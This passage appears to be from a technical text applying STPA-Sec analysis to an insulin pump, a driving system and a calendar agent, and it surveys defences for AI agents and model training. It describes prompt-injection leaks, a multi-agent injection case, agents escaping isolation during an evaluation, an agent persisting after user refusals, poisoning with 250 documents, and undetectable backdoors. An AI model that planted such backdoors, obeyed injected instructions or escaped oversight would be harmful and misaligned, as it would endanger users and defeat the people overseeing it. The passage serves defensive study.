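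Adding protections sometimes prevented fewer accidents. Against both attacks together, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, while the driver with limits and independent emergency braking prevented 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver, who might have steered to safety. That does not explain why the driver with limits but no emergency braking prevented even fewer. An analyst should therefore test the protections together and specify which one has priority in each context.

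A tighter steering limit would give the driver more time, but it could also prevent the car from following an ordinary bend. The insulin cap and the meal dose conflict in the same way. A similar solution would be to make the limit depend on the car's position in its lane, provided that an independent sensor measures that position.

### State, model, time and control power

Every rule more precise than a fixed cap needs the system's true state, and the openpilot results show how much protection is lost without it. Such a rule also needs a model that matches current conditions. When Chen and colleagues reduced the road's friction by 75 per cent, as on ice, the share of false-curve accidents prevented fell from 47 to 18 per cent. The protections were unchanged, but the car responded to them differently. The analyst should record the range of conditions that the model covers and require a component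 to detect when the system leaves that range. For example, a car might detect ice from wheel slip and reduce its maximum speed.

The monitor must also detect the problem and complete its response before the harm occurs. The steering attacks left about 1.4 seconds, so a warning to the driver could not work. In the insulin simulations, hazards took about three hours to develop, which is enough time for a warning and a finger-prick test.

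Slow processes can still be hard to correct. A pump can withhold insulin but cannot remove insulin already in the body, and Zhou and colleagues found that this limited how many hazards their first monitor could prevent. If the patient has already received too much, something other than the pump has to correct it, usually the patient eating sugar. The constraint should therefore require an alarm loud enough to wake the patient and, if the patient does not respond, a call to someone who can help. If neither is dependable at night, the clinician has to set a lower night-time cap, because the pump cannot otherwise limit the harm.

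## Limiting which tools a language-model agent can use

An insulin pump accepts one kind of command, so an engineer can set a numerical limit on it. A language-model agent chooses among several tools and fills in the arguments of each call. Engineers limit it by placing a gate between the model and the tools, with rules about which calls may go through.

### Five things to limit

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions that its task requires. This is harder for an agent than for ordinary software because the task changes with every request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to grant a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. For the calendar agent, the analyst can narrow the grant in five ways:

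| What to limit | Too broad | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Everything the calendar and mail services offer | `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email` |
| Arguments | Email to any address | Email only to attendees of the meeting that moved |
| Credentials | The user's mail password | A token that can send mail but not read it, held outside the model |
| Duration | Until someone revokes the permission | Until the agent has resolved the conflict |
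| What the agent has already read | No restriction | No free-text email after reading a private event |

When one agent serves many people, a shared credential can let them bypass their access limits. Suppose a company's agent uses a single account that can read every calendar. An employee who isn't allowed to see the director's calendar could ask the agent for it, and the calendar service would return it because the agent's account has permission. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. The agent should instead use a credential that belongs to the person making the request, so that the service applies that person's permissions.

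Developers can't leave the choice of tools to the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 models tested chose a more powerful one in over 30 per cent of cases.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30 to 33 per cent of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2 per cent of the Google ones had more than one minimal set, and these sets authorised different operations. Risk scales were little help in choosing between them. Microsoft's scale gave the same level to a set that reached 355 endpoints (the addresses where a service accepts requests) and one that reached 11. An STPA-Sec analyst can compare the sets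 by the losses each would make possible.

### When permitted actions combine

The agent needs two permitted calls to leak the medical appointment, one to read the user's events and one to send email. A gate that checks each call against a list of permitted tools would allow both, because whether it allows `send_email` doesn't depend on what the agent has read.

Describing each tool once and writing rules about the descriptions is more practical than listing the dangerous pairs. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools, and some leaks take three steps.

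*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers least privilege necessary against planted instructions but describes writing the policies for it as an unsolved problem. Doshi and colleagues use STPA to address this problem.

### From losses to rules about tools

For the calendar example, Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the user's interest in privacy and the attendees' interest in prompt notice. The agent must not disclose private event details to people who should not have them, and it must tell attendees when it changes a meeting. These requirements cover both a command the agent should not give and one it should not withhold.

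Each requirement then becomes a rule that a program could check:

- **Information flow:** data from a private event must not reach an email to someone who may not read that event.
- **Sequence:** every call to `update_event` must be followed by a call to `send_email`.

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers, which the calendar agent could use as follows:

- **Block:** refuse to send private details to a colleague.
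- **Require:** make sure that a notice follows a change.
- **Allow:** let the agent read the calendar without asking.
- **Confirm:** ask the user before moving a meeting with a client.

With the tiers, the analyst must decide in advance how much freedom each action gets. The user has to answer questions only about actions in the last tier.

To apply these rules, a gate needs information about what each tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. The labels would describe a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust it. The analyst could then write one rule that keeps private data away from every tool that sends data outside, including tools added later.

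The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets tool suppliers attach hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no evaluation of whether agents use them. Security should not depend on the model using these hints, so the gate that allows or blocks tool calls has to read them itself.

A dishonest supplier could label a tool that uploads text as one that only reads it. The gate would then let private data out even though it applied its rules correctly. The organisation that runs the agent should therefore assign the labels, tie each one to a particular version of the tool, and treat any unlabelled tool as untrusted and able to send data outside.

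Doshi and colleagues checked their approach in Alloy, a program that searches every case up to a chosen size for violations of a stated property. A search limited to five tool calls would miss a leak that takes six. Their formal model is also small, and they left the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls to future work. The check therefore supports the logic of the rules but provides no evidence about how a running agent would behave under them.

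### A rule that blocking cannot enforce

The sequence rule has the same form as Ray's rule that a confirmation must follow every payment, so a gate that can only allow or block calls cannot enforce it. Once the agent has moved a meeting, the gate can block every other action until the agent sends the email, but it cannot make an idle agent send it.

The usual fix is to reverse the order, so that the agent can call `update_event` only after sending the notice. The gate can enforce this, but if the update then fails, the attendees have received false information. Replacing the two tools with one that changes the meeting and queues a standard notice in the same transaction would be better, because the agent could no longer do one without the other.

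Another option is a gate that can act. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can stop the action, ask the user, have a language model re-examine the action, or carry out a different action. For the calendar agent, a rule could run at the end of the task, check whether a meeting has changed without a notice, and send one if so. If the agent crashed before finishing, the rule would never run, so a deadline on the calendar server would still be safer.

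In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in a set of robot tasks. The results depend on who writes the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot tasks, about 96 per cent of the actions flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazardous actions.

The two calendar rules can also conflict. Once the agent has read about the medical appointment, the sequence rule requires an email, but the information-flow rule may forbid it. The fixed template of old and new meeting times resolves the conflict if software fills it in.

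### Tracking what the agent has read

To enforce the information-flow rule, the gate has to track which data influenced an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

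When a text depends on several items, only someone who may read all of them may read the result. If *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the permitted readers of the items and *R* is the set of recipients, the gate allows the email only if:

*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Suppose only the user may read the medical appointment, but Ana, Ben and the user may all read the work meeting. The permitted readers of an email based on both are {user} ∩ {user, Ana, Ben} = {user}, so the gate blocks the email from being sent to Ana.

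A second policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. This stops an instruction planted in an invitation from triggering an email. The analyst needs both policies, because this one would not have stopped the leak in Doshi and colleagues' example, where the user had typed in the appointment and the data was trusted.

The labels severely limit what the agent can do. A gate can't detect which parts of the input a language model used, so it has to treat the model's output as depending on all of them. After the agent reads one untrusted invitation, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and it can't take any further consequential actions.

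FIDES reduces this drawback by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If it needs information about the contents, a second model without tools can answer in a restricted form. A "yes" or "no" answer to "does this email request a meeting?" may be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction.

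Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with an older model, GPT-4o. After removing cases the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against any agent with the policies switched on. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
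|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Part of the loss came from the model's difficulty with variables. With the o1 model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent. Other losses were deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and an attack would also come through such instructions.

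No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a developer can't know in advance which data an attacker will use. FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks. If the agent moves meetings at short notice only for medical appointments, coworkers could infer the reason from the change itself, whatever the email contains.

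*APPA* (2026), a successor, helps a blocked agent find a permitted way to continue. In its tests on two other benchmarks, no attack succeeded with enforcement on, while 30 to 39.5 per cent succeeded in matched runs with enforcement off.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. It works in four steps:

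1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each call.

For the calendar agent, the program might list the events, ask the second model for a free time, move the meeting and send the notice. An instruction planted in an invitation could make the second model return the wrong time or steer the program into a different existing branch, but it could not add a new call. False data can still do harm, and in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), only CaMeL's strictest setting stopped every attack that used it.

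The planning model has to write the program before it knows what the tools will return. This is easy for a request like "move the clash to the next free hour" but very hard for "do whatever Ana asks in her email". In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much CaMeL lowered the success rate on a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 for the two strongest, so it may shrink as models improve.

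Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that protecting each agent does not protect a group of them. They set up three agents, all running CaMeL, and told the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator copied the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

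Peters-Gill and colleagues give every request between agents separate fields for instructions and data. The receiving planner never reads the data field, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate fields. They turned off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so the figures measure only the protection of the plan.

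One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any of these defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating this as general robustness, because testers who adapted their attacks to the model succeeded against every frontier model in a large-scale exercise.

A plan that exists before any tool runs can also be checked before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate CaMeL's program into a set of states and use a model checker to search every path through them. In their notation, the sequence rule for the calendar agent would be:

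**AG**(call_update_event ⇒ **AF**(call_send_email))

**AG** means "at every point on every path", and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". If a plan could move a meeting without sending an email, the checker rejects it and returns the path that breaks the rule, so the planning model can repair the plan. This avoids the blocking gate's problem because the checker can examine the agent's future steps. But it can't ensure that the mail server will be working when the program reaches that step.

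Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that breaks it. The checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That gap was expected, since they had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. Their AgentDojo results better show how much legitimate work the two systems prevent. With no attack under way, both blocked the same 17 of 97 ordinary tasks.

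### Permissions that can only shrink

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent, but Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sits between an existing agent and its tools. Its policies list the permitted calls, with conditions on their arguments, such as "`send_email` only to Ana", and it blocks all other calls.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. Because an attacker could manipulate this model too, a solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect automatically if it permits nothing that the current one blocks. If it adds permissions, someone has to approve it, so text planted by an attacker can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

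On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little effect on ordinary tasks, even though Shi and colleagues had it approve every policy expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

These rules limit actions but do not track the flow of information. A rule that permits email to Ana would let the agent tell her about the medical appointment, unless the rule also restricted the text. Rules that restrict only the type of action are weaker still. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on actions, assuming that an attacker already controls the model. In 14 of the cases it classified (78 per cent), the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so only a condition on the action's arguments could have distinguished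 the two.

### Choosing a design

The published figures can't rank these systems, because the tests used different models, tasks and policies. For an STPA-Sec analyst, it is more useful to compare the loss scenarios that each one covers:

| Design | A planted instruction makes the agent email a stranger | The agent reveals a private event to a colleague | The agent moves a meeting without telling anyone |
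|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Blocked, if the invitation is labelled untrusted | Blocked, if the event's readers are correct | Not covered |
| CaMeL | Blocked, because the plan contains no such call | Blocked, with a policy on readers | Covered only if a checker examines the plan |
| Progent | Blocked, if the rules limit recipients | Not covered unless the rules restrict the text | Not covered |
| AgentSpec | Blocked, if someone wrote a rule for it | Depends on a check of the text | Covered, if the agent reaches the end of its task |

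A calendar agent could combine a Progent-style list of recipients, reader labels, and a single tool that moves the meeting and sends the notice. This would cover all three scenarios without requiring any one system in full.

Learned filters are easier to install. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for several simple defences on 76 AgentDojo tasks, again with GPT-4o. A classifier trained to detect planted instructions reduced attack success to 7.9 per cent, but the agent completed only 42.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 67.1 per cent. Having a model select the relevant tools before the agent started reduced attack success to 6.5 per cent, with 69.7 per cent of ordinary tasks completed. Removing unneeded tools is therefore a good first step, even before writing detailed rules.

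Those attacks were fixed in advance, which favours the filters. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a learned filter stopped every fixed attack on a newer model, but attacks that adapted to the filter still got through. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. A filter can add protection, but it can support at best a statistical constraint.

Explicit rules also need adaptive testing, but they have had very little. *guardscope* (2026) identifies only one published test in which the attack adapted to a policy-based monitor. That test used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence remained effective.

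### Asking a person

The confirm tier makes the user an enforcement point. A person can often recognise an inappropriate email that no fixed rule could catch. But the user has to read the request, understand it and be willing to refuse it, and each becomes less likely as requests accumulate.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. This is weak evidence that users were careless, because if only one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines, so tool makers should not treat them as a sign of trust.

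*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of actual problems involving agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often review prevents harm.

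An attacker can also make the agent ask the user for confirmation repeatedly. If a user catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65 per cent. The analyst should therefore grade a constraint that depends on confirmation as statistical, and only after measuring how many harmful requests users catch.

Several design choices would help the user of the calendar agent:

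- The gate asks only about rare actions that are hard to undo, and rules settle the rest.
- The request shows the effect, such as the full email and its recipients, in place of a raw tool call.
- It also shows which private events the agent has read, since the danger may come from the combination.
- Approval covers only that exact email, so the agent can't change the text afterwards.
- A refusal applies to the outcome as well as to the particular call.

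The last point comes from an interview in *Let the Agent Do It?*. After the participant refused several requests, the agent kept trying other approaches, and the participant could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. If the user refuses to let the agent tell Ana about an appointment, the gate should also stop the agent from putting the same details in a meeting description that Ana can read.

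### Routes around the gate

These designs all assume that the agent can act only through the gate. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it can't control tools built into the agent. A calendar agent that can also run code might find the user's mail credential in a file and send an email without calling `send_email`.

The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents had escaped their isolation during an OpenAI evaluation in July, so developers should test the isolation itself. They can do this by running a hostile program in place of the model. The program should try to open network connections, read stored credentials, call the calendar service directly and change the gate's rules, and every attempt should fail.

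## Controlling training data, retraining and model updates

An adversary who cannot get past the pump's dose cap can still try to change the controller behind it. Two loss scenarios for the insulin system lead to the same unsafe dose:

- The adversary registers several meters and uploads false records for months. In these records, a large dose always follows a certain unusual run of readings and always turns out well. The manufacturer retrains the model on them, and the new model commands a large dose whenever that run appears. Such a hidden rule is a backdoor, and the run of readings is its trigger.
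- An intruder in the manufacturer's release server replaces the approved model file with another.

Either attack also invalidates any proof about the original network.

### Putting the developers in the control structure

DeepSTPA, an extension by Qi and colleagues, treats developers as controllers, so the analyst can use it to set constraints on training data. They applied it to a car's emergency brake that learns by trial and error. The unsafe control actions included a developer designing an incomplete reward, such as one that leaves out a secondary goal, and a developer choosing the wrong training settings. They also divide the category "the controller gives the command" into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed commands.

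For the insulin manufacturer, the same approach yields these unsafe control actions:

- The data team adds records to the training set when an adversary has falsified them.
- The release manager approves a model when it contains a backdoor.
- The release manager withholds a rollback when the model in service is commanding unsafe doses.

DeepSTPA also analyzes the network's layers. In the braking example, a layer that scans the image in overly large steps can lose detail the network needs. This analysis helps engineers find design errors, but it is less useful against an adversary because a backdoor doesn't need a design error in any layer.

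Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA but slower and harder to use. They don't report how many hazards each method found, and all their worked examples are mistakes by developers, so the case for using DeepSTPA against attacks is theoretical.

### Constraints in the order of an update

The table follows one update of the dosing model. The third column describes what a mechanism can guarantee, provided the keys and servers are secure.

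| Stage | Constraint | What a mechanism can guarantee | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The intake server must accept records only from registered meters and clinics | Which registered source sent each record | Whether the record is true |
| Dataset | The training job must refuse any dataset that lacks the approved version's signature | Nobody changed the data after approval | Poison that was already there |
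| Source limit | The intake server must admit at most 50 new patients from any one clinic | The count for each registered clinic | One adversary behind several clinics |
| Approval | The repository must refuse a dataset if its collector is also its approver | Two accounts took part | Both people missed the poison, or they worked together |
| Testing | The release server must refuse a model without a complete set of passed tests | The model passed those tests | Its behaviour on other inputs |
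| Staged release | The release server must send a new model to at most 100 patients in the first month | How many patients are exposed | A trigger that nobody has used yet |
| Installation | The dosing service must load only a model that the tester and the release manager have both signed | The file is the approved one | Whether the approved model has a backdoor |
| Rollback | The dosing service must return to a named earlier model within an hour of a signed order | The switch takes place | Whether the earlier model is clean |
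| Learning in service | The dosing service must not change the model's weights | The weights stay fixed between releases | False readings can still distort single doses |

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security for language models, makes a similar distinction. Signatures and provenance records can show that data and model files come from trusted sources, but preventing poisoning in large training pipelines remains an open problem.

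The signature on a model should cover everything that affects the dose, including the configuration file and the code that prepares the readings. The dosing service should check the signature every time it loads the model, because an intruder could change these files after installation.

To find the last clean model for a rollback, the manufacturer must have recorded which version of the dataset produced each release. Suppose false readings entered the data in January, and the manufacturer released new models in March and June. Going back from the June model to the March one would not help, because both learned from the false readings. An adversary could also use rollback to reinstall an old model with a known fault. That model still has a valid signature, so the service must refuse older versions unless it receives a separate signed order.

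### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed why it is a mistake to set the limit on each source as a percentage of a language model's training data.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. Some of the smaller models got half or double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each consisted of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

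The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Now suppose a developer limits each source to 0.001 per cent of the training tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the limit works out as follows:

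| Model | Training tokens | Tokens allowed per source | Poisoned documents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 120,000 | 71 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 2.6 million | 1,547 |

The limit blocks the attack on the small model but allows six times as many documents as the attacker needs for the large one. The constraint gets weaker as the dataset grows, so a developer should limit the number of documents.

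The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The threshold of 250 examples may not hold for every backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made the calendar agent email a stranger might take more examples. The team did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that a real product would go through next. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

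No one in the study trained a dosing network either. The insulin manufacturer can estimate its own threshold by adding false patients to copies of its dataset and recording how many it takes to change the doses. It should count patients rather than readings, because one meter that takes a reading every five minutes produces over 100,000 readings a year. The resulting constraint would be statistical, and a cleverer attack might need fewer false patients.

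A limit per source works only if it is hard to register as a source, which is not the case for text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset, about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest models.

### Voting among separately trained models

A limit on the number of poisoned records can become part of a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method in which developers divide the training data into separate groups, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote.

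Suppose the insulin manufacturer divides its patients into nine groups by a fixed rule based on their identity. For one set of readings, seven models vote for no insulin and two vote for a large dose. All of a patient's records go to the same group, so each false patient can change at most one vote:

| False patients | Votes for no insulin | Votes for a large dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | No insulin |
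| 1 | 6 | 3 | No insulin |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | No insulin |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Large dose |

For these readings, two false patients cannot change the result, whatever their records contain. In general, each false patient can reduce the winner's lead by two votes, so *r* of them cannot change the result if the lead is more than 2*r*.

This defense works without anyone having to find the poisoned data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, unless the trigger would also fool models trained on clean data. But the proof shows only that the poison did not change the vote, so the vote will still be wrong if the clean data leads most of the models to a wrong dose.

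The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, they could certify at least half against nine. A later method, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), improves the guarantee by using each part of the data in several models, in a fixed pattern.

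*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certification to language models, including the tool calls an agent makes. The certificate can give a minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker would need to cause a particular harmful output. Scale is still a problem, because with simple voting, surviving 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes and therefore at least 501 separately trained models. Training that many may be possible for a small dosing network, but hardly for a large language model trained from scratch.

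### Why a fixed test set can miss a trigger

Before releasing a new model, a manufacturer usually tests it on a fixed set of patient records. A backdoored model can easily pass this test because it behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Suppose the trigger is a particular run of three readings, and each reading is equally likely to take any of 300 values. There are 27 million possible runs, so a test set of 10,000 runs has about one chance in 2,700 of containing the trigger. An adversary can reduce that chance further by choosing a run that rarely occurs in real patients. If the test set never changes and its contents leak, the adversary can choose a trigger that it doesn't contain.

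The test set can also be poisoned. If the same intake server supplies the training and test records, false records may end up in both, and the test will then count the dose the backdoor produces as correct. The test records should therefore come from clinics that supply no training data, through a server that the data team cannot write to.

For a small dosing network, a proof of the dose limit is much better than a larger test set, because it covers every trigger whose readings fall within the proved range. The manufacturer should require a new proof for each release and treat a timeout as a failure.

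### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no feasible inspection will find a backdoor, even if the inspector has the model's weights.

They give the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a check for a digital signature inside the model. Ordinary applications fail the check and get an honest decision. For a fee, the company tells a customer how to change the last few digits of the loan amount so that the application carries a valid signature and the model approves it. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the company's key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. Someone who has seen several doctored applications still can't make a new one.

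This protects the backdoor from a tester who can only run the model. Two other constructions also hide it from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. In both, the company trains on the right data with the right algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. One construction applies to a method called random Fourier features. It is undetectable if the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows from the presumed hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The other applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard.

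Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the 2022 result's random Fourier construction, an outsider who doesn't know the secret can find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the backdoor's. The backdoor therefore adds little to the vulnerability neural networks ordinarily have to manipulated inputs.

The paper's own construction gives the trainer a provable advantage. It works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. The trainer has a secret set of changes that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Backdoored and honestly trained models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would seldom distinguish them.

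Other constructions target more familiar networks. The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time on standard image classifiers and reduced their accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Its proof again assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models but relies on a form of program obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

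This means that "the model must contain no backdoor" is a goal the manufacturer can't enforce when it doesn't trust whoever trained the model. None of this is evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a product.

### What a defender can still do

An adversary who can only submit data is weaker than one who runs the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a recogniser. A trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for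 a cryptographically hard one.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, so Kaneko's result helps only after someone has noticed the attack. It also doesn't apply if the adversary tampers with the weights or the random numbers.

This is a strong reason to keep those who supply data away from the training computers. It also suggests another constraint, that a second team must supply the random numbers, repeat the training and obtain the same file. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed a similar safeguard, in which the customer supplies the randomness and checks that the training ran correctly. They warned that it suits a customer who only rents computing power. If the supplier also designs the training, the customer has no agreed procedure to check against.

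Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows how to do this when the correct outputs follow a simple pattern, such as a straight line. Suppose the right dose is (glucose − 100)/50, which is 2 units at a reading of 200. The dosing service could query the model at 150 and 250 instead of 200, then average the outputs, 1 and 3, to get the same dose. A backdoor triggered only by 200 would then have no effect. The actual method chooses its queries at random and combines many outputs, so that an adversary cannot prepare for them.

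The method is less useful for insulin dosing, where a manufacturer uses a neural network because the right dose does not vary linearly with the inputs. It might still protect a simple part of the calculation, such as the correction for a high glucose reading.

Further training on trusted data is easier to arrange, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that such training does not protect against every attack. An attacker can build the 2022 signature backdoor to survive this training. The pump's dose cap is still needed because it limits the harm from an undetected backdoor.

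### Setting retraining limits in advance

A manufacturer can put many of these constraints into a single predetermined change control plan, which it submits to the FDA along with a device that uses AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), recommends that the manufacturer describe each planned change; explain how it will collect data, retrain, test and update; and assess the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be unable to sell the device legally.

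In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, which resembles the insulin system, software recommends ventilator settings and the manufacturer plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the new model. In another version, the manufacturer has to judge answers by a different standard from the one in the plan, so the change no longer conforms to the plan.

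Several of the recommendations are useful against an adversary. Developers should have no access to the test data, and a model that fails its criteria must not go into service. The guidance also includes questions about what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version.

Its advice to compare each new model with both the previous version and the original is especially valuable. If a manufacturer allowed each release to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by ten points over ten releases without any of them failing a test. An adversary who poisons the data slowly would benefit from such a rule.

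A plan for the dosing model might look like this. The numbers are illustrations.

| Part of the plan | Limit for the dosing model |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights only. The inputs, the network's design and the dose caps stay the same |
| Data | Signed readings from adults, with at most 50 new patients from any one clinic |
| Training | A second team supplies the random numbers and reproduces the file |
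| Tests | No more unsafe doses than the previous model or the original, on patients from separate clinics, and a completed proof of the dose limit |
| Release | 100 patients for a month, then 1,000, then everyone, with a signed approval at each stage |
| Rollback | Two unexplained cases of severe low glucose return every patient to the last clean model |

The first stage of the release is more useful for limiting harm than for measuring safety. If none of the 100 patients has a severe low in the month, the true monthly rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An adversary can also wait until every patient has the model before using the trigger.

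### Learning while in service

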